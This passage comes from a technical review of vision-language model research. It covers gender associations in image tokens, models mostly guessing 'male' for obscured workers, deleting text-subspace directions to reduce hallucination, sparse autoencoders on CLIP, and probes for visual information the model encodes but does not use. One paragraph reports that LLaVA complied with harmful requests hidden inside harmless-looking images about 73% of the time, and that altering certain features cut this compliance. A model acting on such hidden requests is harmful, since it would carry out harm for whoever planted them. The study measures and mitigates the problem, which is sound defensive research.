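Here t is the image token, ℓ is the layer and gᵢ is the label of the i-th neighbour. The paper uses k = 20. If 14 of a token's neighbours are female words and 6 are male, its score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score ranges from −1, when all the neighbours are male words, to +1, when all are female.

An image's score is the average of the 5% of its token scores that are furthest from zero. In an image with 400 tokens, 20 tokens count and the other 380 are ignored. If 12 of the 20 score 0.8 and 8 score −0.6, the image scores (12 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.6)/20 = 0.24, which leans female.

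The method compares each token only with male and female words, so even a token for a vase gets a gender score. Adding a list of neutral words would show whether the token is close to either gendered list or just closer to one than the other. The projection is also somewhat doubtful, because LALS needs a new vector for each image token, while LatentLens, as Krojer and colleagues describe it, only finds the nearest stored hidden states. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that every score depends on the projection and that they have not tested how sensitive the results are to it.

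LALS responds to visible gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues made four versions of the same kitchen image, with nobody, a man, a woman, and both. The empty room scored close to zero, and adding a person produced a score of the expected sign at that person's position. Images of a construction site showed the same pattern. Across ten images without people, the average score was 0.001.

They also shuffled the male and female labels on the words, which removed 98% of the signal. This rules out very little, because with random labels a token's 20 neighbours include about as many of one label as the other, so the average is close to zero for almost any token. The test shows that the score depends on which words are labelled male and female, but it can't show whether an image token is near "mother" because of the person or the flowers.

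The size of the drop also depends on how a study combines its scores. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, compared phrases about work with photographs of male and female faces in four CLIP-style models. They averaged the absolute values of the associations, so positive and negative values could not cancel, and with random labels the average was still about half its original value. This baseline is more demanding, but several of the scores for particular kinds of work are hard to trust because they lie outside their own confidence intervals.

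A linear probe provides a more independent check on LALS. Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained one on 200 images of people whose gender was visible, and it identified gender with 97% accuracy at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous images, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52. The researchers don't state how many images they compared, but the reported p-value of 0.003 implies about 30. A sample of that size is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. Even at 0.52, the two measures share only 27% of their variance, so they would often disagree about an individual image.

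### What the models answered

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, usually 60 for each. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL2.5. They asked the model what the person was doing and, in a separate prompt, to guess in one word whether the person was male or female.

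When asked only for a description, the models mostly did not mention gender. LLaVA was an exception for some occupations, describing 80% of the delivery drivers and 43% of the florists as male. When they had to guess, all four models strongly favoured "male". The table compares their guesses with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest model |
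|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 59–88% |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Waiter | 69.8% | 98–100% |

Every model labelled hairdressers male at least 88% of the time, although about 92% of hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four models usually labelled female. No single guess is wrong, because the pictures don't show the person's gender, but the pattern doesn't match occupational statistics. A model that relied on stored knowledge about who does each job would have guessed "female" for most waiters and nearly all hairdressers.

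Asking for reasons didn't remove the pattern. In one example, Qwen2-VL wrote that a flower shop is "typically associated with women", added that a florist can be of any gender, and then guessed "male".

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then compared the guesses with LALS at the middle layers. Both the image tokens and the guesses leaned male for firefighters, construction workers and several other occupations, and female for nurses and makeup artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, among other occupations, the image tokens leaned female but the guesses were mostly male across the four models. No occupation had image tokens that leaned male and guesses that were mostly female.

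The mismatches show that the nearest words do not determine the answer. Something else must favour "male", and Marin-Llobet and colleagues look for it in the later layers.

### Why the female association fades

LALS was computed at each layer, using 25 images per occupation. For florists and the other mismatched occupations, the score rose through the early layers, levelled off at 25% to 40% of the normalised scale, and dropped sharply near the end, sometimes becoming male. For nurses and makeup artists, it peaked at 50% to 80% and then declined but stayed female. Scores for male occupations stayed male and mostly grew stronger. Results were broadly similar across the four models, although in LLaVA the female scores fell towards zero without changing sign.

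Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. A simpler explanation that fits the same curves is that the late layers shift every image's score toward male by the same amount. Suppose nurses score 0.6 at the middle layers, florists 0.3 and firefighters −0.3, and the late layers subtract 0.3 from each. The scores become 0.3, 0 and −0.6, so the nurse's female association weakens, the florist's disappears and the firefighter's male association grows. Scoring images of empty rooms at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general shift should affect those scores too.

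The idea of a filter has a more basic problem. Image tokens influence the answer only when text tokens attend to them, and in the final layer, text tokens attend to the image tokens as they were one layer earlier. The image tokens' final hidden states therefore have no effect on the answer, so the disappearance of a female association there does not filter it out of the answer. If the text tokens had already picked up the relevant information from the image tokens in the middle layers, the later fading would be a side effect.

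A general preference for "male" would explain the mismatches without a filter. In the log-odds formula from Barua and colleagues, evidence adds to the model's initial preference. For example, if the log-odds of "female" were −2 without a picture (a probability of 12%), a picture of a florist that added 1 would raise the probability to 27%, and the model would still guess "male". A picture of a nurse that added 3 would raise it to 73%, and the model would guess "female". The model would therefore give the answers Marin-Llobet and colleagues observed even if the female association reached the last token intact.

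The obvious test is to have each model guess the worker's gender without a picture. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they did this to measure each model's initial preference, but they don't report the results. In their discussion, they suggest that the models have a prior toward workers being male. They treat this prior as the reason for the filter, but a strong enough prior would make the filter unnecessary.

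Training is another possible source of the late decline. The version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, showed a milder decline. So the decline is present before instruction tuning, though tuning seems to strengthen it.

### What the picture contributes

Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether the words alone produce the pattern by giving Qwen2-VL occupation names without pictures and computing LALS on the text tokens. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female association grew in the late layers, whereas it had faded with pictures. They conclude that the decline is specific to images and that the gender associations come from the vision encoder.

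The contrast supports only part of that conclusion. In the late layers, a text token helps predict the next word, which after "nurse" may well be "she". An image token has no next word to predict, so the two would probably behave differently in the last layers even if both got their gender associations from the language model. A closer test would keep the picture and follow the text tokens of the question, since those tokens pass information on to the answer.

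Marin-Llobet and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by recolouring one piece of clothing and leaving the rest of the image alone. Changing nurses' scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled their female score at layer 8 of Qwen2-VL. A pink hat roughly halved the male score for construction workers. Clothing colour therefore affects which words the image tokens resemble.

This could happen without the model inferring anything about the wearer. A token for pink cloth may resemble the word "pink", which lies close to female words, and LALS would count that as a female association. Recolouring a wall or a bucket in the same picture would show whether the effect depends on the colour being on the person. Choi and colleagues found that clothing colour can change a model's description of someone, but the recolouring experiment here measured only the internal scores.

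Colour also shows how much a small cue can matter, which is a concern when an image generator makes the pictures. Gemini may tend to draw a faceless florist with narrower shoulders, a particular apron or warmer colours. One person checked every image and removed those with visible signs of gender, but a vision encoder might pick up regularities that a person misses. The empty scenes add to this concern, because if an empty kitchen or building site scores close to zero, much of the score in the ambiguous pictures presumably comes from the figures, whose appearance the generator chose.

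As a check, Marin-Llobet and colleagues computed LALS on ten real photographs each of construction workers and nurses. Across layers, the scores correlated with those for the generated images at 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, and only the first correlation was statistically significant. The p-values match a correlation over seven points, probably layers, so they reflect how similar the curves' shapes are, not how consistent the individual photographs are. The nurse photographs also included doctors. The check did not cover florists, hairdressers or preschool teachers, the occupations where the mismatch occurs.

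### Removing and adding a gender direction

Marin-Llobet and colleagues did intervene on the image tokens. They averaged the word embeddings on each list, subtracted the male average from the female one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction d from male to female words. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they removed each image token's component along d:

h ← h − (h · d) d

The subtraction sets a token's component along d to 0, whether the token extends 2 units towards the female words or 2 units towards the male words. Everything at right angles to d stays the same.

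LALS fell by about 60% to 90% for the occupations that leaned female. With 20 pictures per occupation, "female" guesses also dropped, from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. They stayed at 0% for firefighters.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a direction shared by image and text tokens affects an answer, because d comes entirely from words and the edit changes only image tokens. But the evidence is thin, because the change for librarians amounts to two pictures, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't report removing a random direction for comparison.

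Removing d should erase male associations as well as female ones, yet in the firefighter case the model still answered "male" every time. One would expect this if "male" is the default answer and doesn't depend on the image tokens lying close to male words.

The experiment is less informative about the mismatches. Preschool teachers count as a mismatch when the four models' answers are combined, but Qwen2-VL labelled most of these 20 pictures female before the edit. Removing the direction made the model answer "female" less often, which shows that the association had some effect. This result doesn't explain why answers for florists so often go against the association.

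In the opposite experiment, Marin-Llobet and colleagues added a female direction to the image tokens. They calculated the direction from pictures of visibly female and male people, and tested it on 30 images for each of three mismatched occupations. As they increased its strength, "female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA, these guesses reached about 97% before the text began to break down. Random vectors of the same length changed the results by only a few points, so merely disturbing the tokens doesn't explain the effect.

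Adding the direction had an effect only at the middle layers. At late layers, the same strength did nothing. Marin-Llobet and colleagues advise caution here because hidden states have several times the norm at late layers, so the same addition makes a smaller relative change. But if image tokens at late layers do have no influence on the guess, the fading of the female association at those layers can't be what produces the answer "male".

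Adding the difference between pictures of women and pictures of men is close to making the person look female, so a model that recognises women should then describe a woman. The result is good evidence that the model can use gender information in its middle-layer image tokens. It is less certain that the fainter association in an ambiguous picture works the same way. The added direction came from images, while LALS and the removed direction came from words, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues don't claim that the two directions are the same.

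In both experiments, a stronger female direction in the image tokens produced more "female" answers. The resemblance to words helped the picture influence the answer, but was sometimes too weak to overcome the preference for "male". The overlap explanation instead predicts a loss of visual content, and testing that requires a way to separate the part of an image token it shares with text from the rest.

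## Separating the shared part of an embedding from the image-only and text-only parts

Saini and colleagues make the most direct claim that overlap causes bias. They blame language override on image tokens that extend too far along the main text directions. To test this, they split each image token into a shared part along those directions and a remainder, then deleted some of the shared part to see whether the model made fewer mistakes.

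### The text subspace and the alignment score

They took captions from the pretraining data, collected the vectors for the captions' tokens and applied PCA. This gives an average text vector m and a list of components k₁ to k_K, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The directions that these components span form the text subspace. For an image token v, the alignment score is the length of the part of v − m inside the text subspace, divided by the full length of v − m:

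Align = ‖Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ‖ / ‖v − m‖

The score runs from 0 to 1, and Saini and colleagues average it over the image tokens at each layer. The average was high in the early to middle layers and dropped sharply when they left the top components out of the text subspace. They also compared text subspaces from several caption datasets and found that the top components were nearly the same in all of them, while the lower ones differed. They conclude that training forces image tokens onto a few directions that contain a universal linguistic bias.

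The score needed to show overlap depends on the number of components, K. A random vector with d entries scores about √(K/d). If d is 4,096, that is 0.16 for 100 components and 0.49 for 1,000, so a score of 0.5 could mean strong overlap with 100 components but no more than chance with 1,000. The paper doesn't describe a baseline of this kind.

The drop in score from leaving out the top 2 of 100 components is more informative, because leaving them out would barely change a random vector's score (from 0.156 to 0.155). A large drop therefore means that image tokens extend unusually far along those two components, but not that they lie near any words. Suppose words range from −4 to 4 along the first text component, with an average of 0, and every image token is near 100. Each image token would score close to 1, although no word is near it. Because the formula subtracts the text average and not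 the image average, it can count the gap between images and text as alignment.

A gap in some other direction instead lowers the alignment score. In the earlier four-vector example, images and words vary along the same direction, but the cat image scores only 0.12 because most of its distance from the average word lies along the first entry. Once a later layer closes that gap, the score rises to 1. The alignment score therefore mixes shared directions with distance, the two kinds of overlap that most need separating.

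Nor does attention require a high score, since Chameleon answers questions about pictures with image and text tokens nearly at right angles.

### Deleting the top components

The edit replaces each image token v with

v′ = v − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

where the sum now covers only the top few components. Saini and colleagues applied it to two models without retraining them. The table shows the results on the hallucination test POPE and on CHAIR, which checks the objects that a model mentions in its captions.

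| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE score | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| Captions that mention a nonexistent object (%) | 35.24 → 29.80 | 52.80 → 45.60 |
| Mentioned objects that don't exist (%) | 10.40 → 8.20 | 15.80 → 12.99 |
| Real objects that the captions mention (%) | 67.10 → 67.48 | 77.90 → 75.11 |

LLaVA's recall (last row) fell by nearly 3 points, so part of its improvement may come from more cautious captions. Caution can't easily explain the result for Qwen, whose recall stayed the same. In the test with dining tables, the edit reduced false reports of people, cups and bottles by more than half on average.

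Four other methods that don't target the text subspace achieved much of the same improvement. One of them, DMAS, which steers a model's hidden states differently, raised Qwen's POPE score to 88.3 and lowered the share of captions with a nonexistent object to 31.20%. On AMBER, another hallucination test, a decoding method called SID reduced LLaVA's rate of false objects from 9.20% to 6.24%, compared with 6.74% for the edit. The edit did best on Qwen's recall, which all four alternatives lowered. In LLaVA, the edit lowered recall more than any of the alternatives did.

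Saini and colleagues also applied the edit during training. They froze the vision encoder and language model, trained only the connector, and removed the top two text components from its output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised caption scores by 1.65 to 3.50 points out of 100 across two models and two datasets. They attribute the gain entirely to the removal of linguistic bias, but their experiment shows only that removing these two components helped, not whether their origin in language was the reason.

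The formula has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. Take the dot product of v′ with any deleted component kⱼ:

v′ · kⱼ = v · kⱼ − (v − m) · kⱼ = m · kⱼ

After the edit, every image token has exactly the same value along kⱼ as the average text vector. Image tokens that sat at 100, far beyond all the words, would move to 0, in the middle of them. In fact, the edit can never move an image token further from the average text vector, because

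‖v′ − m‖² = ‖v − m‖² − Σᵢ ((v − m) · kᵢ)²

The edit reduces overlap as measured by the alignment score but increases it as measured by distance, so a drop in hallucination could be attributed to either change. The edit certainly erases the differences between image tokens along the deleted components.

### Does the improvement come from removing language?

The top components seem unlikely to cause the errors attributed to them. A model that reports a cup on an empty table must associate cups with tables specifically, and two directions that hardly vary between datasets can hardly encode thousands of such associations. The associations are more likely to lie in the lower components or in the model's weights. Deleting the top components could still reduce false reports of cups, but probably by making visual detail easier for the model to use.

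Saini and colleagues support that idea with a linear probe. They trained a ridge classifier, which penalizes large weights, to detect 80 kinds of object from the image tokens. It performed better at every layer after they removed the top text components, and they conclude that these components had been masking visual information.

Removing directions can't add information that a linear classifier could not already read. If P is the projection that deletes the top components and w is a set of classifier weights, then

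w · (Pv) = (Pw) · v

A classifier with weights Pw on the original token can therefore give the same score as one with weights w on the edited token, because it can absorb the constant that the edit adds. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best classifier on the original tokens must do at least as well as the best one on the edited tokens. Any improvement from the edit must come from how the probe learns. Deleting directions with large, irrelevant variation can help a classifier generalise from limited data. The pooling step could also matter. For each kind of object, the probe gives a picture the highest score that any of its tokens receives, so one token with an extreme value could determine the result.

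A language model could benefit for a similar reason. Many models rescale each hidden state before attention, so a large component in one direction shrinks all the others. In the earlier image token (6, 1.5, 0.5), the second entry stands for "cat" and the third for "dog". The token's length is 6.2, and after rescaling to length 1 the difference between cat and dog is 0.16. If the edit sets the first entry to 0, the length falls to 1.6 and the rescaled difference grows to 0.63. The next layer then receives a difference nearly four times as large, although the edit added no information about the animal. The effect is the same whether the first entry stands for grammar, brightness or nothing at all.

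The same arithmetic explains the paper's logit lens results. In layers 26 to 28, image tokens decoded to punctuation and words such as "a" and "in" before the edit, and to "bench", "deck" or "refrigerator" afterwards. In the example with three vocabulary words, setting the first entry of (6, 1.5, 0.5) to 0 changes the reading from "the" to "cat", which then has a probability of 84%, but leaves the odds of "cat" over "dog" exactly the same. The original readings also fit the overlap explanation poorly, because an image token filled with associations about tables from language should decode to "cup" rather than "a".

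To show that language is responsible for the benefit, researchers would have to delete other directions and find that this helps less. Random directions would be too easy a comparison, because in a vector with 4,096 entries, two of them typically contain only about 1/2,000 of the squared length. A fair test would delete directions along which image tokens vary just as much but text does not. Saini and colleagues report neither comparison. They varied the number of deleted components and the layer of the edit, which shows how sensitive the method is to its settings but not why it works.

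### Splitting CLIP's embeddings with sparse autoencoders

PCA on caption embeddings finds the directions in which those embeddings vary most, whether or not image embeddings also vary in those directions. Sparse autoencoders can separate the shared and unshared parts more explicitly, because researchers can check whether each feature responds to images, text or both.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can get this division wrong. It might learn one feature for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog", even if the model represents both in the same way. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, address this by assuming that a truly shared concept has the same average energy, or squared activation, in images and in text. They trained their autoencoder to minimise

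L = L_SAE − (β/b) Σᵢ zᵢ(image) · zᵢ(text)

L_SAE is the usual reconstruction loss, b is the number of pairs in a batch, and zᵢ(image) and zᵢ(text) are the feature activations for a matching image and caption, scaled to length 1. The second term rewards the autoencoder for using the same features for both. The weight β is only about 0.0001, because too large a value would distort the features.

A reward like this might lead the autoencoder to find shared features that don't exist. To check, Dhimoïla and colleagues generated artificial embeddings from known features. When the shared features were identical in both kinds of input, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 for recovering their pattern of use, and the new one scored 0.52. When the features differed between the two kinds of input, both autoencoders scored about 0.82, so the reward didn't make recovery worse.

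They then trained both autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six dual-encoder models in the CLIP and SigLIP families. Most features responded to both images and text, usually to things such as colours, objects and actions. A small number responded to only one kind of input but had very high energy. Some of these single-modality features responded to cropping errors in images or patterns of names in text. Deleting all the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap, and the models still matched images with captions about as well as before.

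Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that deleting single-modality information preserves rankings whenever the image-only and text-only parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. For example, a cat image could have the vector (3, 0, 1, 0), the word "cat" (0, 3, 1, 0) and the word "dog" (0, 3, 0, 1), where only images use the first entry and only text uses the second. The image's dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "dog". Deleting the first two entries changes neither dot product, so the ranking stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the cat image and "cat" rises from 0.1 to 1.

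This improves on earlier attempts. Subtracting group means leaves the two distributions visibly different, as Sharma and Saxena also found. Schrodi and colleagues deleted the few entries in which CLIP's image and text embeddings differ most, but according to Dhimoïla and colleagues, this left the gap open and reduced performance. The deleted entries evidently also contained shared information.

The results don't show that shared features carry the entire match between images and text. By one of the paper's measures, shared features accounted for 16.6 times as much of the match as single-modality features in one OpenCLIP model, but only 1.5 times as much in SigLIP 2. Deleting the single-modality features had almost no effect on search in five of the six models. In the sixth, CLIP ViT-B/32, the paper's measure of lost recall was 0.125, compared with at most 0.021 in the others. The tests also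 use the autoencoder's reconstructions, which miss between 12% and 26% of the variance in the original embeddings, and the missing part could include fine visual detail.

Text-only features affect arithmetic with embeddings. To search for a sapphire, one might take the vector for a photograph of a ruby and add a text vector for the change from red to blue. The sum usually looks unlike any real image embedding, because the text vector includes text-only features. Adding only the shared features produced more realistic vectors in all six models. SigLIP 2's score fell from 0.99 to 0.61 on a scale where higher scores mean less realistic vectors. This is a small case of text distorting an image representation through text-only features rather than shared directions.

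### A comparison with random deletions

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that researchers should use the modality gap and not just try to eliminate it. They sort the individual entries of CLIP's embeddings with a modality dominance score. For entry d, it is the average over M matching pairs of

|image value| / (|image value| + |text value|)

An entry counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, and as text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below.

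They deleted each group of entries and trained a classifier on the rest, then did the same with random groups of equal size. Image classification accuracy fell from 77.6% with all the entries to 75.0% without the 426 image-dominant ones and to 75.7% without 426 random ones. Text classification accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.3% without the 554 text-dominant entries and to 69.3% without 554 random ones. Most of each loss therefore came from deleting that many entries, whatever their type. Without the random deletions for comparison, the effect of deleting a particular type would have looked three or four times as large as it was. The experiments on the text subspace lack this kind of check.

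The grouping is also less clear than the names suggest. Yan and colleagues describe shared entries as the majority, but list only 44 out of 1,024 in the deletion test. Text-dominant entries still respond to images, though less strongly than to text.

Another of their tests links CLIP's features to the behavior of a decoder-based model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. When given harmless-looking pictures that contained a hidden harmful request, the model complied 73.26% of the time. They then adjusted the pictures so that some of their CLIP features matched those of a picture with a friendly message. Adjusting text-dominant features cut compliance to 24.89%, compared with 35.44% for shared features, 54.28% for a random selection and 62.71% for image-dominant features.

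Here the text-dominant features clearly did better than random ones, so directions used mostly for text can affect how LLaVA responds to a picture. But the harmful content was a message in words, and text-dominant features may be where an image encoder represents writing. That would help a model read a sign, but it wouldn't lead the model to report a cup that isn't there.

Gender information was also split unevenly between image-dominant and text-dominant features. Deleting image-dominant features from photographs reduced recognition of women by 17.65% and of men by 5.64%. Deleting text-dominant features from descriptions reduced it by 7.27% for women and 28.67% for men. Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents femininity mainly through visual cues, including stereotyped ones such as hair accessories. Deleting either type of feature to reduce bias could therefore make a model worse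 at recognising one gender.

### Text-specific features in models that write answers

Unlike the previous two studies, Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2025) looked inside language models. In *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, they trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the last-layer hidden states of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, PaliGemma 2 and Chameleon to find out why such models, when their hidden states are used as embeddings, are much worse than CLIP at finding the right caption for an image. Most of the features responded mainly to text. CLIP and SigLIP 2 had a more even split between image and text features, and more features shared by both.

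They conclude that these models push visual information into the text space and so lose some of it. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the image tokens' last-layer states have no effect on the answer. An ordinary autoencoder may also split shared concepts into separate image and text features, as Dhimoïla and colleagues showed with artificial data. That problem would affect CLIP too, so the difference between the two kinds of model is more believable than the exact proportions.

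Chameleon poses a further difficulty because its features are also mostly text-specific, even though its image and text tokens occupy separate regions. Feng and colleagues ranked each model's features by how well they connect images with text and by energy, then measured the agreement between the top 1% of each ranking. The agreement was 0.86 in Chameleon, the highest of all the models, and 0.68 in CLIP. This measure ranks features within one model, so it can be high even when the model does little to bring images and text together.

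Their deletion experiment closely resembles the one on hallucination. They found the 1% of features that contributed most to the similarity between images and captions, and removed the main directions those features span. Search improved in all four models, apparently because the dominant features had made all images and captions look alike. The share of images whose correct caption ranked first rose from 5.60% to 13.16% in Qwen2-VL and from 5.94% to 23.18% in PaliGemma 2.

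Feng and colleagues then tried whitening, which does not depend on where a direction comes from. It subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation along every direction, so directions with spreads of 6 and 0.5 both end up with a spread of about 1. Qwen2-VL ranked a correct caption in the top five for 15.44% of images originally, 29.52% after the removal and 72.62% after whitening. The other models also improved after the removal, and improved more after whitening.

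This result is the closest available substitute for the missing comparison with non-text directions. It suggests that a few directions with very high variance can hide useful detail, whether or not they relate to language. It is imperfect because whitening uses separate averages for images and captions, which also closes the gap between their means. These models also don't answer questions by searching with averaged hidden states. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the top text components cause trouble because they are large, which is the simpler reading of the hallucination results.

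### Closing the gap on purpose

Other researchers treat the distance between images and text as a fault to correct, for varying reasons. *Fill the Gap* (2025) points out that the gap prevents most VLMs' raw embeddings from working in searches of mixed collections. In *AlignVLM*, Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) are concerned with language models receiving image tokens unlike anything in their text training.

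Their connector can only output weighted averages of word embeddings. For each image patch it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, then averages the entries' embeddings with those probabilities as weights:

image token = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

If the vocabulary contained only "cat" at (−3, 1, 0) and "dog" at (−3, 0, 1), a patch that was 80% cat and 20% dog would become (−3, 0.8, 0.2). Every image token must lie within the region that the word embeddings enclose.

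Masry and colleagues found that their connector helped, although by the overlap explanation it should lead to language override. After the same training with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the average score on nine document benchmarks was 58.81 with their connector and 53.06 with the usual small network. When they added strong random noise to the vision encoder's output, the scores fell to 57.14 and 27.52.

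A connector that is robust to noise because it ignores small differences may also miss details that matter. The benchmark scores rule out the extreme case, in which the connector gives the same output for every picture, but two of the paper's examples show a milder version. In a test that required models to restore partly covered words, the model read "Gorden" as "Garden" and "Llanengan" as "Llanongan". The first error replaces the printed word with a more familiar one, as the overlap explanation predicts. But Masry and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, and on the test as a whole their connector beat the usual one by 10.18 points on hard items and 14.41 on easy ones.

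The connector also tended to turn patches of blank paper into mixtures of punctuation embeddings, perhaps because blank space and punctuation both separate pieces of text. So an image token can lie among word embeddings without having those words' usual meaning. Averaged over all the patches in 100 documents, no vocabulary entry had a probability above 0.0118. This average doesn't show how many words each patch matches. If every patch matched one word perfectly and 100 words were equally common, each word's average probability would still be only 0.01. The average therefore can't establish Masry and colleagues' inference that a patch contains too much information to match a few words.

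Yu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Gap–Driven Subspace Alignment Training Paradigm For Multimodal Large Language Models*, close the gap by making text embeddings resemble image embeddings. They first trained a dual encoder to see what the gap consists of. Part of it was a nearly constant offset. The rest varied from pair to pair, and within the main subspace its variance was more than 1,000 times larger along the strongest direction than along the weakest. Shifting the means does not remove this variation.

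Their method, ReAlign (unrelated to Feng and colleagues' whitening method of the same name), adjusts text embeddings in three steps. It moves their average to that of the image embeddings, matches the total variance, and corrects the shift caused by scaling the vectors back to length 1. The adjusted text embeddings then replace images in the first stage of VLM training, when only the connector learns. The second stage uses real images. Yu and colleagues report that this works better than conventional training on large collections of image–caption pairs.

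If so, text can replace images during much of a connector's training, which supports half of the original idea about a shared space. Yu and colleagues use real images afterwards because statistical alignment may lose fine visual detail. This is close to the concern that Saini and colleagues raise, except that the substitute Yu and colleagues use is text from the beginning, so it never contained that detail.

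Keeping vectors in the subspace of image embeddings sometimes helps. *Fill the GAP* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that produces intermediate vectors as a kind of visual working memory while it reasons. A PCA-based projection returns those vectors to the image subspace, and ablations indicate that this projection contributes to better scores.

### Different measures behind the same dispute

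Saini and colleagues present their work as an argument against methods such as AlignVLM, which they say compress visual information into the text space. But the studies change different vectors in different ways and evaluate the results on different tasks.

| Study | What changes | How it changes | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saini and colleagues | Image tokens | Take the text average along the top text components | False objects in answers and captions |
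| Masry and colleagues | Connector output | Becomes a weighted average of word embeddings | Questions about documents |
| Yu and colleagues | Text embeddings | Take on the mean and variance of image embeddings | VLM training with fewer image–caption pairs |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | Dual-encoder embeddings | Lose their image-only and text-only features | Matching images with captions |
| Feng and colleagues | Averaged last-layer states | Lose their dominant directions, or go through whitening | Search |

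The first two changes in the table are compatible, since an image token could satisfy both at once. The average of all the word embeddings lies inside the region that AlignVLM allows, and so do many vectors that match this average along the top two components but differ from it in other directions. The edit that supposedly frees image tokens from text also moves them closer to the text average, as AlignVLM's constraint probably does.

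The results from dual encoders don't settle the question either. Dhimoïla and colleagues closed the gap by deleting what images and text don't share, whereas Saini and colleagues deleted part of what they take to be shared. Both report little or no harm to performance, which would be a contradiction if the two kinds of model stored information in the same way. Dhimoïla and colleagues say their findings may not extend to models that generate text.

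Researchers still disagree about whether image tokens that lie closer to text make a decoder-based VLM more likely to report what is typical rather than what the image shows. AlignVLM would be a good model for testing this because its connector forces image tokens to overlap with text, and it can be compared with an otherwise identical model that has an ordinary connector. Masry and colleagues tested the two on documents, where the visual content is mostly text and familiar words are usually the right answer. Testing them on photographs of three-legged birds or bare dining tables would show whether the extra overlap makes the model less accurate about what is in the picture.

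## Information the model holds but does not use

A model can give a wrong answer even when the visual detail is intact. Its hidden states may contain the information that a traffic light is red while the model answers "green". A model can also fail to use stored knowledge. For example, it may state a fact about Stonehenge when the question names the monument, but not when the question refers to it only through a picture. The overlap explanation is that image tokens lose visual detail because they lie too close to text. If most errors come from unused information instead, moving image tokens away from text would not address their cause.

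### What a probe can show

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on many inputs and save the hidden state h at one layer. Each hidden state gets a label, such as 1 if the traffic light in the picture is red and 0 if it isn't. The probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The model stays fixed while training adjusts the weights w and the number b until p is near 1 for red lights and near 0 for the others. The researchers then measure accuracy on pictures they left out of training.

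A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the information from the hidden state, but not that the model's later layers use it. Suppose the second entry of a hidden state is 1 for a red light and −1 for a green one, but every later weight that multiplies this entry is 0. A probe would identify the color correctly every time, but changing the entry could never change the model's answer.

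Probes can also succeed by memorising. A hidden state usually reveals what kind of object is in the picture, so a probe could learn that fire engines are red and bananas are yellow without reading the colour. A control task measures how well a probe can do by memorising. Researchers give each kind of object an arbitrary label, such as A for every fire engine and B for every banana, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels on new pictures. The probe can succeed only by recognising the object and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on colour and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on the control task, its 95% on colour would be weak evidence that the hidden state encodes colour. High selectivity rules out memorising, but the model may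 still not use the information.

### Visual detail that does not reach the answer

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used probes to estimate how often a model answers wrongly although its image tokens contain the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, with a list of options to choose from. Their probe, VELens, has three steps:

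1. Apply the logit lens at every layer to the image tokens inside a box around the object.
2. Score the correct value by the share of competing words that rank below it. "Red" competes with ten other colours in four spellings each, so if it beats 36 of those 40, the token scores 0.9. Average the scores over the box to get one number per layer.
3. Give these numbers to a logistic regression, which learns from the photographs' annotations to tell values that are present from values that are absent.

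A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes detect it. The best combination separated present from absent values with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. VELens uses only one number per layer, so it is less able to memorise labels than a probe on the full hidden state. It also did well on colours, materials and shapes that it wasn't trained on, which memorised labels couldn't explain.

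The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and let q be the probability that the probes find nothing when it is absent. They found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, and the errors that really lack evidence must account for no more than that:

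q(1 − μ) ≤ 0.156, so μ ≥ 1 − 0.156/q

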